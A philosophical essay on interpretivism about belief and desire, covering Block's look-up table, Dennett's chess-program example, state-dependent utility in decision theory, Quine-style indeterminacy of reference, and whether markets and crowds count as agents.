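Whether the reply succeeds depends on what the computer does. If it reasons and remembers in something like the way a brain does, it is not absurd to say that the computer and the body together believe things, so interpretivism's answer is not wrong. If it looks up each movement in a table, there is no agent on Mars either. The programmers cannot be the agent, because they finished their work before the conversation began and never receive the interrogator's questions. Peacocke's marionette is therefore not a counterexample as it stands, but Block's table is one if it lacks attitudes, wherever it is kept.

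### Mölder and the empty head

Bruno Mölder's *Mind Ascribed* (2010) defends interpretivism by limiting what interpreters may interpret. He grants that predictive success is not enough for something to have beliefs. Folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their attitudes, includes the view that people have beliefs and that tables and lecterns do not. On his approach, folk psychology does not cover bodies with empty heads either, so it excludes the marionette, however well the intentional stance predicts its behavior.

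This restriction looks weaker given Mölder's later work. In *Mind Re-ascribed*, Mölder (2018) leaves it to folk practice whether a believer needs a brain. He cites studies in which people readily ascribed beliefs and intentions to groups, robots and ghosts, and concludes that a brain is not necessary. If ghosts can count as believers, it is hard to see why the marionette should be excluded for lacking a brain.

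Mölder can answer that only stable ascriptions count, meaning those that need no revision, and that anyone who looked inside the marionette's skull would revise theirs. But he also argues that hidden factors cannot override the ordinary criteria for applying words like "belief". For example, if a person meets all the ordinary conditions for an attitude but lacks some covert property, he thinks it makes no sense to say that the person lacks the attitude. The marionette's empty skull seems to be such a hidden factor, at least until someone looks inside.

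Block's robot raises a further difficulty because its look-up table is inside its head. If people would stop ascribing beliefs and desires to the robot on learning about the table, folk psychology already contains a condition on inner workings, and interpretivists need to say what it is. If people would not stop, the restriction does not exclude the robot.

### How much to ask of the inside

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gives the strictest version of the internal-representation constraint. On his view, to believe that it will rain is to stand in the right computational relation to an inner sentence that means that it will rain. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, separates Fodor's claim that beliefs and desires are inner states with definite contents that help to cause behaviour from his claim that these states form a language-like system. Fodor defends the latter claim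 in an appendix with separate arguments.

Someone can therefore accept inner representations without accepting inner sentences. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan distinguishes a representation's content from its vehicle, which is a physical state with causal powers. An inner map could be a vehicle, and perhaps a group's records or a trained network's activations could be too.

Block's condition is weaker still. He imagines Martians who behave just like us but whose minds work differently. For example, one species might reason directly in English, while the other first translates English into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that these Martians are intelligent, so he requires only that the behaviour not come from processing as elementary as the table's. He says the table lacks "richness", but admits that he cannot say much about what richness consists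 in.

One argument for some constraint is that explanations in terms of attitudes seem to give causes, while a prediction can succeed without giving one. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, point out that sailors on the Atlantic coast of the United States reliably predict a south-west wind in fair summer weather, though few know why it blows. Someone who says that a man took an umbrella because he believed it would rain claims to know why he took it, and successfully predicting that he would take it does not establish that claim.

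Slors (2015), in *Interpretivism and the Meaning of Mental State Ascriptions*, argues against this view. To ascribe to John the belief that Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands is to predict what he would do in a range of situations, such as answering "Amsterdam" when asked or pointing to the right place on a map. If John has inner states with the right causal roles, they explain why these predictions hold, but they do not make the ascription true. Slors also draws on Gilbert Ryle's argument that we must be able to tell intelligent behaviour apart from sneezes and hiccups before we can look for its inner causes. Once we can do that, he argues, the inner causes add nothing to what we mean by calling the behaviour intelligent.

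Ryle's argument establishes less than Slors needs. People could also pick out gold before they knew any chemistry, and they were right to stop counting some of their examples as gold when they learned more. Block treats intelligence the same way, following Putnam's suggestion that something can meet all the usual criteria for a kind and still not belong to it. Mölder prefers Dennett's comparison of ordinary mental concepts to the concept of dust. Scientists could not discover that dust was really something else, because dust has no hidden nature.

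The dispute depends largely on whether belief is more like gold, which has a single hidden nature, or dust, which does not. Neither comparison seems quite right. Block's Martian example suggests that belief has no single hidden nature. But if we learned that all of someone's replies came from a look-up table, we would have a reason to withdraw what we had said about her beliefs, and no discovery about dust would give us a comparable reason to stop calling it dust.

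### The queen that comes out early

Dennett's best-known example against inner sentences came from a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contained many levels of explicit representation, but nothing in it meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from the rest of the computation. For instance, a program could tend to bring its queen out early because it scores positions partly by how many squares its pieces can reach, and a queen in the open can reach many.

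If every attitude requires an inner sentence with the same content, the designer's remark was false. Someone who accepts this requirement can say that the remark described a habit rather than a belief. Fodor and Lepore mention a chess player who reliably falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. His opponents can exploit this weakness without knowing what is wrong with his planning or supposing that he believes he should lose pieces to knights. The program's tendency to bring its queen out early might be a weakness of the same kind.

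Whether the chess program has an attitude about bringing its queen out early, or only a habit, depends on how varied its behaviour is. If it always plays one stored queen move at the start, it has only a habit. If it clears different pawns out of the way in different positions, or turns down good moves that would shut the queen in, its behaviour has the kind of unity that Bennett requires. The only remaining reason to deny it the attitude is that no inner sentence matches it. That standard would also rule out many human beliefs. Someone who has never considered whether trams are heavier than teaspoons presumably believes that they are, without having stored a sentence about it. Fodor could reply that this belief follows from sentences the person has stored. But nothing in the chess program need imply that queens should come out early.

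Replacing sentences with representations of some other kind does not help, because the program has no sentence, map or other state with the content that its queen should come out early. So any constraint that requires a separate inner state for each attitude fails to accommodate the program.

A constraint on the system as a whole does better, because it doesn't require each attitude to have an inner state of its own. The chess program represents the position of the pieces and the available moves, and its fondness for its queen arises from how these representations combine to select a move. We can therefore require that the behaviour on which we base the ascriptions come from inner states that carry information about the system's situation, and that the same states contribute to many different responses.

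Block's table fails this condition because its entries do not draw on shared information. If the Netherlands changed its capital, the programmers would have to correct every stored conversation in which the subject could come up. In the chess program, by contrast, moving one bishop in the internal record of the board can change the scores of many moves. This shared use of information is at least part of the richness that Block could not define, and his Martians can have it however their minds work. A simple thermostat lacks it because the bend of its metal strip controls only one switch.

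The condition may still admit systems that Block would exclude. He describes a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. It can solve the same equations repeatedly, so it may avoid an explosion of search. Block thinks that it is not intelligent, though he admits that his argument is incomplete. Anyone who finds the computer on Mars a plausible agent may be willing to count this computer as one too.

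An interpretivist who accepts the condition makes a concession to functionalism, but only about whether something has attitudes at all. Interpretation can still determine which attitudes it has, so the condition does little to answer the indeterminacy objection. Fodor's stricter view would do more. Dennett's review discusses a young child who uses the word "father" and recognises his own father, but shows no sign of having the concepts of a male or a parent. Fodor holds that there is a fact about which concept the child has, though perhaps nobody could ever know it. Similarly, inner sentences might determine which of two interpretations is correct when both fit all of someone's behaviour. If we require only the right kind of processing in the system as a whole, both interpretations can remain acceptable.

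## The umbrella carrier: different beliefs and desires behind the same choices

Even when nobody doubts that someone has beliefs and desires, her choices may not show which ones she has. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to work. To explain why, an interpreter has to ascribe to her both an opinion about the weather and preferences about getting wet and carrying things. Decision theorists express the opinion as a probability and the preferences as utilities, which are numbers that measure how much she values each outcome. To find the expected value of an option, they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. They assume she chooses the option with the highest expected value.

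Two interpreters could explain her choice as follows.

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Utility of having the umbrella in rain | 6 | 6 |
| Utility of having the umbrella on a dry day | 3 | 1 |
| Utility of having no umbrella in rain | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of having no umbrella on a dry day | 6 | 2 |
| Expected value of taking it | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Expected value of leaving it | 3 | 1.5 |

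She should take the umbrella on both readings, but her beliefs and desires differ between them. On Reading 1, she thinks rain is as likely as not, and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a real nuisance to her. On Reading 2, she thinks rain is unlikely but hardly minds carrying the umbrella, so she takes it just in case.

Offering her more options doesn't help us choose between the readings. Suppose that on Reading 1 a raincoat has a utility of 4 whether or not it rains, so its expected value is 4. On Reading 2 its utility is 4 in rain and 4/3 on a dry day, and its expected value is 2. On both readings, she prefers the umbrella to the raincoat and the raincoat to nothing.

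### The rule behind the two readings

Reading 2 comes from Reading 1 by a procedure that works for any number of states and acts:

1. Choose a positive factor for each state and multiply the state's probability by it.
2. Divide the resulting numbers by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Divide every utility in each state by that state's factor.

In symbols, where p is the probability of a state, u the utility of the act's outcome in that state, k the state's factor and Z the total from step 2:

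```
new expected value = sum of (k × p / Z) × (u / k)
                   = (sum of p × u) / Z
                   = old expected value / Z
```

The factors cancel, and dividing every expected value by the same total doesn't change the ranking of the acts. In the example, the factor is 1 for rain and 3 for a dry day, so the total is 1/2 + 3/2 = 2 and every expected value halves. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, points out that the new probabilities can be any numbers that add up to 1, as long as no state that was possible becomes impossible. An interpreter could even say that the woman is 99 per cent sure of rain. Her choices would still make sense if carrying an umbrella on a dry day were about fifty times as bad for her as a soaking.

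Watching her learn doesn't help us tell the two readings apart either. Suppose she sees dark clouds, which are twice as likely before rain as before a dry day. The probability of rain rises from 1/2 to 2/3 on Reading 1 and from 1/4 to 2/5 on Reading 2. The expected values of taking and leaving the umbrella become 5 and 2 on Reading 1, and 3 and 1.2 on Reading 2. Taking it is now two and a half times as good as leaving it on both readings, and the two ratios would remain equal after further evidence.

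### What Savage's theorem assumes

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, they maximise expected utility for exactly one set of probabilities, provided that a given consequence is worth the same whatever the state (here, the weather). The utilities are fixed too, apart from the choice of scale. This result seems to show that choices reveal beliefs, but it depends on the proviso, which *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* describes as an implicit assumption. If the value of a consequence may depend on the state, the procedure above produces other probabilities that fit the same preferences.

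Savage's axioms rule out some ways that utilities could depend on the state. If someone prefers ice cream to soup on hot days and soup to ice cream on cold ones, her choices will violate the axiom that replacing a worse consequence with a better one never makes an act worse. But dividing all the utilities in a state by a positive number never reverses a preference within that state, so the axioms cannot rule it out.

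The assumption can fail even when the prize is money, because money may be worth more to someone in one kind of weather than in another. Suppose the woman doesn't care whether she wins £10 if it rains or £10 if it stays dry. She may think the two equally likely and value the money equally in both cases, or she may think rain has a probability of only 1/4 and value money three times as much when it rains, perhaps because she then needs a taxi.

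Baccelli adapts a more troubling example from the statistician Mark Schervish and colleagues. A dollar will buy one euro if the government wins an election and half a euro if it loses. An investor is indifferent between receiving a dollar if the government wins and receiving a dollar if it loses. If dollars have constant value for him, he gives victory a probability of 1/2. A euro is then worth twice as much to him after a defeat, when it buys two dollars instead of one. If euros have constant value for him instead, he gives victory a probability of 1/3. Both interpretations fit the same preferences, and each assumes constant utility for one currency. Telling an interpreter to assume constant utilities therefore doesn't settle what the investor believes, unless the interpreter already knows something about what he wants the money for.

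One could instead describe each consequence so fully that it includes everything the person cares about. Its value then plausibly doesn't depend on anything else. But many such consequences can occur in only one state, and Savage's method requires acts that have the same consequence in every state, such as one that leaves the woman soaked by rain even if no rain falls. Gaifman and Liu, in *Context-dependent Utilities*, treat these constant acts as a problem for Savage and develop a version of his theory without them.

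The economist Edi Karni calls the assumption a convention with no consequences for choice. This accurately describes its role in the mathematics, but it does little to justify the assumption as a claim about what someone actually believes, since we could adopt a different convention without changing anyone's opinion about the weather.

### When she can affect the weather on her walk

The ambiguity can disappear if a person's acts influence which state occurs. The woman cannot stop the rain, but suppose that leaving early reduces the chance of rain during her walk from 1/2 to 1/4, and that she doesn't otherwise care when she leaves. On Reading 1, leaving early without an umbrella has an expected value of 3/4 × 6 = 4.5, the same as leaving late with one, so she should be indifferent between them. On Reading 2, leaving late with the umbrella has an expected value of 2.25, while leaving early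 without it has an expected value of at most 2, even if she is certain to stay dry. So if she is indifferent between the two options, Reading 2 is wrong.

The procedure fails here because the probability of rain differs between her acts, so the totals in step 2 also differ, and dividing by them can change the ranking. Baccelli, developing an idea of the economist Jacques Drèze, proves more generally that no alternative reading is possible if a person's acts bring enough independent variation into the probabilities. When there are only two states, two acts with different probabilities are enough.

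Several economists had concluded that choices can reveal people's beliefs about events only when people can influence those events. Baccelli shows that this is too strict. Suppose the woman can't influence the weather but isn't sure whether the chance of rain is 1/4 or 1/2, and judges each option by whichever chance makes it look worse. For taking the umbrella, that is 1/4, because she will probably have carried it for nothing, and for leaving it behind, it is 1/2. Because she applies different probabilities to different acts, the same mathematics can identify those probabilities.

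This result counts against the idea that a rationality threshold would remove the indeterminacy. A person who maximises expected utility with a single set of probabilities fully meets the usual standard of rational choice, yet ordinary choices don't identify her beliefs. Both umbrella readings describe such a person. Baccelli also warns that the result about cautious people depends on the further assumption that a state's effect on utility doesn't vary from act to act, which choices cannot confirm. And the probabilities that the method identifies in a cautious person may reflect her caution as well as her beliefs.

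### Changes of scale and changes of mind

Some indeterminacy is harmless. Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, quotes an example of Davidson's. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 correctly represent how much someone values three alternatives, then −17, −2 and 13 represent it equally well. We can convert the first set into the second by multiplying by 15 and subtracting 32. Both sets put the alternatives in the same order, with the middle one exactly halfway between the others, so they describe the same desires.

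Davidson relies on cases like this when he compares rival interpretations to temperature scales. We use numbers to keep track of temperatures and our own sentences to keep track of other people's thoughts. Pietroski defends the comparison by pointing out that water has a definite freezing point even though we can call it 32 degrees Fahrenheit or 0 degrees Celsius. As Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson thinks that equally good theories can ascribe different beliefs to a person while each captures everything there is to capture.

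Rawling doubts that the comparison works. Changing from feet to metres leaves the objects and their order of length the same, but changing from one interpretation to another changes the attitudes themselves. Rawling imagines one interpreter who takes a movement to be a signal, which requires a complicated set of intentions and beliefs, and another who takes it to be a scratch. The second interpretation need not include any belief that corresponds to the intention to signal. The two interpretations have to share only the behaviour and the dispositions to behave. Rawling concludes that if every such interpretation were correct, there would be no attitudes for them to be correct about.

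Rawling mentions that, as Davidson accepts, no formula converts one interpretation into another. The umbrella example shows that having a formula wouldn't be enough to make indeterminacy harmless. A simple, exact formula converts Reading 1 into Reading 2, yet the readings differ on what the woman thinks and wants. On Reading 1, she values having an umbrella in the rain exactly as much as having her hands free on a dry day, since both have a utility of 6. On Reading 2, the utilities are 6 and 2, and no change of scale could make equal utilities unequal.

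*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* develops this point into a general test. The paper distinguishes constructivists, who treat probabilities as a way of describing patterns in a person's preferences, from realists, who think that degrees of belief exist independently of preferences and help to cause them. A realist can accept that very different numbers sometimes represent the same degrees of belief. For example, we could multiply all the probabilities by 10, or replace each probability p with 10 to the power p, as long as we adjusted the rule for combining them with utilities. The paper compares this with measuring lengths on a scale where we find the length of the whole by multiplying the lengths of the parts instead of adding them. These changes pass the test because each old number for a belief or desire corresponds to exactly one new number. Changing to state-dependent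 utilities fails it, because equally valued outcomes can receive different numbers in different states, so for a realist the change describes a different psychology.

A constructivist would reply that the woman's preferences are the same and there is no further psychology to describe. An interpretivist who considered only choices would have to agree, but most people would find this hard to accept. On an interpretation that changes the probability of rain to 3/4 and adjusts the utilities to match, she takes the umbrella because she expects rain, although she hates carrying it. On Reading 2, she takes it despite expecting a dry day. People ordinarily treat these as competing explanations and think that at most one is true.

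### What else an interpreter can use

Besides the woman's choices, an ideal interpreter knows whether she would look surprised if it rained, what forecasts she has read and what she would say if asked. Baccelli sets verbal reports aside because he is examining a method in economics in which only choices count as evidence. Interpretivists have no reason to accept that restriction.

Lewis's constraints on interpretation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, show how this evidence helps. Lewis requires an interpretation to give the person good reasons for what she does, and both readings do this. His version of charity also requires that, as far as possible, she believe what she ought to believe given her evidence, and desire what she ought to desire. If she has just read a reliable forecast that gives rain a probability of 1/2, charity favours Reading 1. It also counts heavily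 against the interpretation on which she would rather be soaked fifty times than carry an umbrella on a dry day. Finally, Lewis requires that a speaker be willing to assert only what she takes to be very probably true. If she says rain is about as likely as heads on a fair coin, an interpreter who prefers Reading 2 has to treat her as insincere or mistaken about her own opinion, or give "likely" an unusual meaning.

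These constraints work well for an adult who talks about the weather. They work less well for an animal that cannot talk, and may hardly work at all for a machine whose only behaviour is choosing moves. A theorem about inferring rewards from behaviour, discussed later with a game-playing network, makes the problem worse. Speech can mislead too, since people sometimes plan on the basis of something they accept but don't believe.

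An internal-representation constraint could separate the readings even without speech. Suppose scientists found one kind of state in the woman's brain that tracked how likely things were and another that tracked how much she wanted them. If the state for rain had the same strength as the state for heads on a fair coin, that would be evidence for Reading 1. A bet would not provide the same evidence, because on Reading 2 she would still be indifferent between winning £10 if it rains and winning £10 if the coin lands heads, as long as the extra value she places on money in the rain makes up for the lower probability.

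But this requires more of her brain than the shared use of information that Block's look-up table lacked. To choose between the readings, we would need to find separate states for belief and desire, and a way to compare the strengths of different beliefs. If her brain instead had a single state that combined each outcome's probability with its value, she would make the same choices and both readings would still fit. A realist would then have to say that she has no definite degree of belief about rain, or look for some other fact that settles which reading is right.

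### Two observers who disagree about the errors

The umbrella readings predict exactly the same choices. In "Real Patterns", Dennett considers a more ordinary disagreement, in which two observers find different patterns in the same behaviour and neither pattern fits perfectly. Each observer treats some of the other's pattern as noise. They may ascribe very different beliefs to the same person, and even make different predictions, while both predict well enough to profit by betting on what the person does.

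Suppose two neighbours have watched a man leave for work on 20 mornings. One thinks he trusts the forecast and sometimes forgets to check it. The other thinks he ignores forecasts, looks at the sky, and occasionally gives in to his wife, who has read the forecast. On 14 mornings the forecast and the sky agreed, and he did what both neighbours expected. On the other six, he followed the forecast three times and the sky three times. Each neighbour is right about 17 mornings and has to explain away a different three.

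Dennett allows more than one real pattern in the same behaviour, so he holds that there may be no deeper fact about which observer is right. An observer might reasonably prefer one pattern because it is simpler or because its mistakes matter less to him. In a 2018 statement quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett says that two interpretations can always "tie for first". He adds that one may turn out to be much better in the end, but that we shouldn't count on it.

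Davidson's comparison with temperature scales does not help here, because two correct scales never lead to different predictions. On the next morning when the forecast and the sky conflict, one neighbour will expect an umbrella and the other won't. An ideal interpreter would know what the man will do that morning and on every similar occasion. She might notice that he follows the forecast on weekdays and the sky at weekends, or that he follows the forecast only when his wife is at home. An interpretation that included this would predict his behaviour better than either neighbour's. Dennett needs a case in which every improvement to one interpretation is matched by an equally good improvement to its rival, however much the interpreter learns. It is much harder to believe that this happens often with people than that two neighbours' interpretations can predict equally well over 20 mornings.

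Functionalists would reply that if the man checked the forecast on his telephone and thought about it before picking up his umbrella, he took it because of the forecast, and the neighbour who blamed his wife was wrong about that morning. But other ties between interpretations may have no such answer. Trust in forecasts is a long-term attitude, and a man might have a weak tendency to trust them and a weak tendency to rely on the sky, with no settled view about which is better. In that case Dennett's verdict seems right, because saying that he really trusts one of them would attribute to him a definite opinion he has never formed.

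### Rabbits and Rome

All these interpreters agree that the person's beliefs are about rain, umbrellas and forecasts. Quine questioned even this, because his translator could take "gavagai" to refer either to rabbits or to undetached rabbit-parts. The obvious test is to point to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot and ask the speaker whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, the word seems to refer to the whole rabbit.

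Quine replied that anyone using the test has already assumed how to translate the words for "is the same as". If they mean "is part of the same rabbit as", the speaker should also say yes when "gavagai" refers to rabbit-parts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to devise stronger versions of the test, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard argued that a translator could always adjust the rest of the dictionary to fit. But each adjustment makes the dictionary stranger and more complicated, which matters if simplicity counts in favour of an interpretation.

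The permutation argument generalises Quine's point so that nobody has to search for clever translations one by one. Davidson's version begins with the sentence "Rome is a city in Italy". Let "Rome" refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and let "is a city in Italy" apply to every area 100 miles south of a city in Italy. The sentence is still true, and for any other name of a place it will be true or false exactly as before. The general recipe is:

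1. Pair every object with an object, so that each object appears exactly once on each side. The result is a permutation.
2. Reinterpret each name so that it refers to the partner of what it referred to before.
3. Reinterpret each predicate so that it applies to the partners of the things that it applied to before.

Rome's partner is now among the partners of the cities exactly when Rome was among the cities. The same holds for predicates that relate several things and for sentences about everything or something, so no sentence changes from true to false. An interpreter who cares only about which sentences are true has no reason to prefer the standard interpretation to any of the others.

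This does less damage to beliefs than it may seem. The standard and the shifted interpretation of the sentence about Rome are true in exactly the same possible circumstances. If a belief is just a matter of taking the world to be one way rather than another, the speaker has the same belief on both interpretations. The same is true of rabbits and undetached rabbit-parts, since there can't be one without the other. The interpretations differ in which objects her words and thoughts are about. Davidson regarded this as one more harmless choice of scale. The comparison is most convincing here, because the rule for converting one interpretation into the other preserves both her behaviour and when each of her beliefs would be true.

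Other philosophers, including Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock, find the conclusion unacceptable because it also applies to our own words. We each seem to know whether we are talking about rabbits or their parts. Quine's defender can reply that everyone will sincerely say "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits", and that this sentence is true on either interpretation as long as we reinterpret both occurrences of the word. So the sentence cannot refute Quine, but it is still just as hard to believe that there is no fact about which we mean.

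### Causes and natural properties

The easiest way to exclude the area south of Rome is to require that a word refer to something that causes people to use it. Rome has had far more to do with people's use of the word "Rome" than the area 100 miles away has. Hilary Putnam objected that this requirement is only more theory, because we state it in words such as "cause", which a permutation can also reinterpret. But the proposal is that reference depends on causation itself, whatever anyone says about it, and not just that an interpretation must make a sentence about causation true. In the same way, a law that cars must have brakes requires brakes, not just a suitable definition of "brakes".

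Causation does little to rule out interpretations in terms of rabbit-parts, since a speaker who sees a rabbit usually sees part of it. It also doesn't rule out interpretations that use the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented property "grue". A word that means grue applies to green things up to a certain time and to blue things afterwards. If that time is far enough in the future, every emerald that has caused anyone to say "green" has been both green and grue. The difference matters because the woman believes that emeralds will be blue after that time if she believes they are grue, but not if she believes they are green.

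Lewis answered Putnam by proposing that some properties are better candidates for meaning than others. Green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't. Lewis called the best candidates natural properties and took it as a basic fact about the world that some properties are perfectly natural. When two interpretations otherwise fit equally well, the correct one is whichever assigns the words properties that are more natural. This rules out grue and the most contrived permutations. It also rules out being 100 miles south of a city, since that is a more roundabout property than being a city.

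Naturalness less clearly excludes undetached rabbit-parts. We can define them in a few words in terms of rabbits, so rabbits have at most a small advantage. Lewis wrote in 1975 that we should be suspicious of any method that claimed to settle whether "gavagai" applied to lasting rabbits or to brief stages of them. He was willing to accept mild indeterminacy of this kind.

Naturalness could also select the wrong interpretation, giving our words definite meanings other than the ones we thought they had. For Lewis, the perfectly natural properties are probably those of fundamental physics, and other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in terms of these. A definition of "rabbit" in terms of particles would be extremely long. If our language is simple and the world is complicated enough, some bizarre interpretation, perhaps one on which our words refer to numbers, might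 have a shorter definition overall than the interpretation we intended.

In later work on radical interpretation, the philosopher Robert Williams relies more on rationality. He distinguishes being coherent from being reasonable in a fuller sense, which includes drawing sensible conclusions from evidence and wanting things worth wanting. On his view, the correct interpretation is the one that makes a person as reasonable as possible in this fuller sense. Someone who has seen many green emeralds would be sensible to expect the next one to be green and foolish to expect emeralds to turn blue on some future date, so we should interpret the woman as believing that emeralds are green. Natural properties matter because sensible people rely on them when they generalise, so we need not say that these properties attract meanings directly.

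The same requirement excludes an interpretation on which the woman believes that nothing exists outside the places she will ever visit or affect. That belief would be coherent and would never interfere with her choices, but she has no evidence for it. The requirement does not exclude the rabbit-parts interpretation, because any good evidence for a rabbit is equally good evidence for an undetached part of one. In the umbrella case, it excludes the more extreme probabilities and, if she has read the forecast, Reading 2. But her evidence might support any probability of rain between 40 and 60 per cent. An interpreter who chose 40 per cent and set the dry-day utilities at 2 and 4 would then do as well as one who chose Reading 1. Dennett's critics seem to ask too much here, since few people have an opinion about the weather precise enough for one of those numbers to be right and the others wrong.

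## Markets, crowds and humanity as a whole

Groups of people are more doubtful candidates for having beliefs and desires than the woman with the umbrella, although we often speak as if they had them. A newspaper reports that the market expects an interest rate cut, and a stadium steward says that the crowd wants to get out.

Such talk often supports good predictions. Suppose a contract pays £1 if the central bank cuts rates next month and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 80p, a reporter may say that the market thinks a cut is 80 per cent likely. Without knowing anything about individual traders, the reporter can predict that share and bond prices will barely move if the bank cuts rates, but will move sharply if it doesn't. The steward can predict that if one gate is locked, people will head for another, and that if all the gates are locked, a few people will climb the fence.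 These different movements serve one purpose, so Bennett's unity condition doesn't exclude crowds.

Some of this talk is only shorthand. In *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, Roelofs borrows Searle's example of people in a park who believed it was going to rain, wanted to stay dry and ran under the gazebo. This may mean only that each of them did so. The steward may likewise mean only that each spectator wants to leave. The market's expectation is harder to explain this way. If traders who put the chance of a cut at 65 per cent hold half the money, and traders who put it at 95 per cent hold the other half, the price may settle at 80p although no trader thinks the chance is 80 per cent. The price, like the umbrella, is also open to rival interpretations, because traders may value money more in a recession, when cuts are more likely.

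Critics of interpretivism about groups also raise the more extreme case of humanity as a whole. We can roughly predict what it will do by ascribing to it the intention to warm the planet, yet hardly anyone thinks that humanity is an agent with that intention. A careful interpreter wouldn't ascribe it either. If clean energy became much cheaper than coal, an agent that wanted warming would go on burning coal, whereas people would presumably switch. A desire for cheap energy, with warming as a side effect, fits their behavior better. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, draws a similar distinction for individuals with the example of a climber who knows the mountains are dangerous and so puts his health at risk knowingly but not deliberately. But this reply only replaces one surprising attitude of humanity with another, the desire for cheap energy.

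### Three standards for a group agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit, who apply Dennett's intentional stance to groups, use a rationality threshold to exclude such cases. In a passage from 2011 that Brown (2023), in *Group belief and direction of fit*, quotes, they say that a group agent must show "at least a modicum of rationality". Its attitudes must meet three standards:

1. They must fit the facts, so its beliefs must respond to evidence.
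2. They must fit each other, so its beliefs and its preferences must be consistent.
3. They must lead to matching action, so it must do what its beliefs suggest will achieve its goals.

The standards allow some mistakes. Pettit describes a robot that stands fallen bottles and cups upright on a table. It has to detect which objects are on their sides and adjust its movements to their size, shape and distance. Odd lighting may mislead it, and it may knock a bottle at the edge onto the floor. It still counts as an agent if it is reliable in normal circumstances.

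Humanity meets the standards less well. It builds coal plants in some places and closes them in others, which fits neither an intention to warm the planet nor a settled intention to cool it. But a single person can want both cheap fuel and a cool planet, and act on each desire at different times. The standards don't set a limit on how much conflict is too much. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen, following Davidson, adds that a group agent must produce speech that we can interpret. Neither humanity as a whole nor a market does this. But the same requirement would exclude infants and dogs if we applied it to individuals.

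A market often meets the first standard well, because prices respond quickly to news. A group whose beliefs are simply those of most of its members can do much worse. Brown imagines ten detectives who all know that a local criminal, Bill, has confessed to a murder and that his fingerprints were on the victim's wallet. Five other facts, about the time and place of the murder, Bill's movements and the trains, together give him an alibi. At least eight of the detectives know each fact, but every detective is missing one. So all ten reasonably believe that Bill is guilty, although the five facts, each known to most of them, show that he is innocent. A betting market among the detectives would do no better, since they would all bet on his guilt. Prices reflect scattered evidence well only when each piece moves the people who have it in the right direction.

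Arbitrage is an effective way of keeping prices in a betting market consistent with each other. Suppose the contract on a cut trades at 80p and a contract on no cut trades at 30p. Anyone can sell one of each for £1.10 and pay out exactly £1. Traders will keep doing this until the prices add up to £1. Few people have an equally reliable way of making their degrees of belief add up to 100 per cent.

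The third standard is harder for a betting market to meet. A trader who expects a cut buys the contract because he wants to make money. But every gain is somebody else's loss, so the market as a whole can't make money, and it is hard to say what else it could want. Markets for ordinary goods are better candidates for having desires, because we can at least try to infer preferences from total purchases.

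### Two shoppers and a contradiction

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only customers for pasta and rice. Each has 10 to spend, and prices change from week to week.

| | Week 1: pasta costs 1, rice costs 2 | Week 2: pasta costs 2, rice costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana buys | 0 pasta, 5 rice | 3 pasta, 4 rice |
| Ben buys | 4 pasta, 3 rice | 5 pasta, 0 rice |
| Total | 4 pasta, 8 rice | 8 pasta, 4 rice |

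Economists infer that someone who buys one basket when she could have afforded another prefers the one she bought. In week 2, Ana could have bought her old basket for only 5, so she prefers the new one. Her week 1 purchase is consistent with this, because the new basket would then have cost 11, more than she could afford. In week 1, Ben could have bought his week 2 basket for 5, so he prefers his week 1 basket. His week 2 purchase is also consistent, because his week 1 basket would then have cost 11, which he couldn't afford.

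Their choices also make sense. Ana lives mainly on rice. When rice is expensive she spends everything on it, and when it is cheap she buys slightly less and adds some pasta. Ben does the same with the foods reversed.

If we treat the market as one shopper with 20 to spend, its preferences are contradictory, even though the two people who make it up are each consistent. In week 1 it buys 4 pasta and 8 rice, although 8 pasta and 4 rice would have cost only 16, so it prefers the first basket. In week 2 it buys 8 pasta and 4 rice, although the other basket would have cost only 16, so it prefers the second.

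### A crowd that prefers in a circle

The same thing can happen to a crowd. Suppose that 300 spectators can leave a stadium by the front gate, leave by the side gate or stay in their seats. They fall into three equal groups:

| Spectators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Front gate | Side gate | Stay |
| 100 | Side gate | Stay | Front gate |
| 100 | Stay | Front gate | Side gate |

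If staying is impossible, 200 of the spectators will leave by the front gate. If the front gate is shut, 200 will leave by the side gate. If the side gate is shut, 200 will stay. An interpreter who takes the crowd to prefer whatever most of its members choose will conclude that it prefers the front gate to the side gate, the side gate to staying, and staying to the front gate. These preferences form a cycle, so the crowd has no sensible ranking of the three options, even though every spectator has one.

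The interpreter could ascribe to the crowd only the attitudes that everyone shares. In this example, the crowd would then have no preferences among the three options. Roelofs points out that allowing more disagreement makes contradictions arise more easily, while demanding more agreement leaves fewer attitudes to ascribe.

Even when all the members of a group share the same desires and beliefs, the group may not act on them. Roelofs describes five soldiers who all want to capture a bunker and have each learned, separately, of a weak spot that several attackers could get through together. Their communications have failed, so none of them can count on support, and nobody attacks. If the group wants whatever its members all want and believes whatever they all believe, then it wants to capture the bunker and believes that a joint attack would do so, but it doesn't attack.

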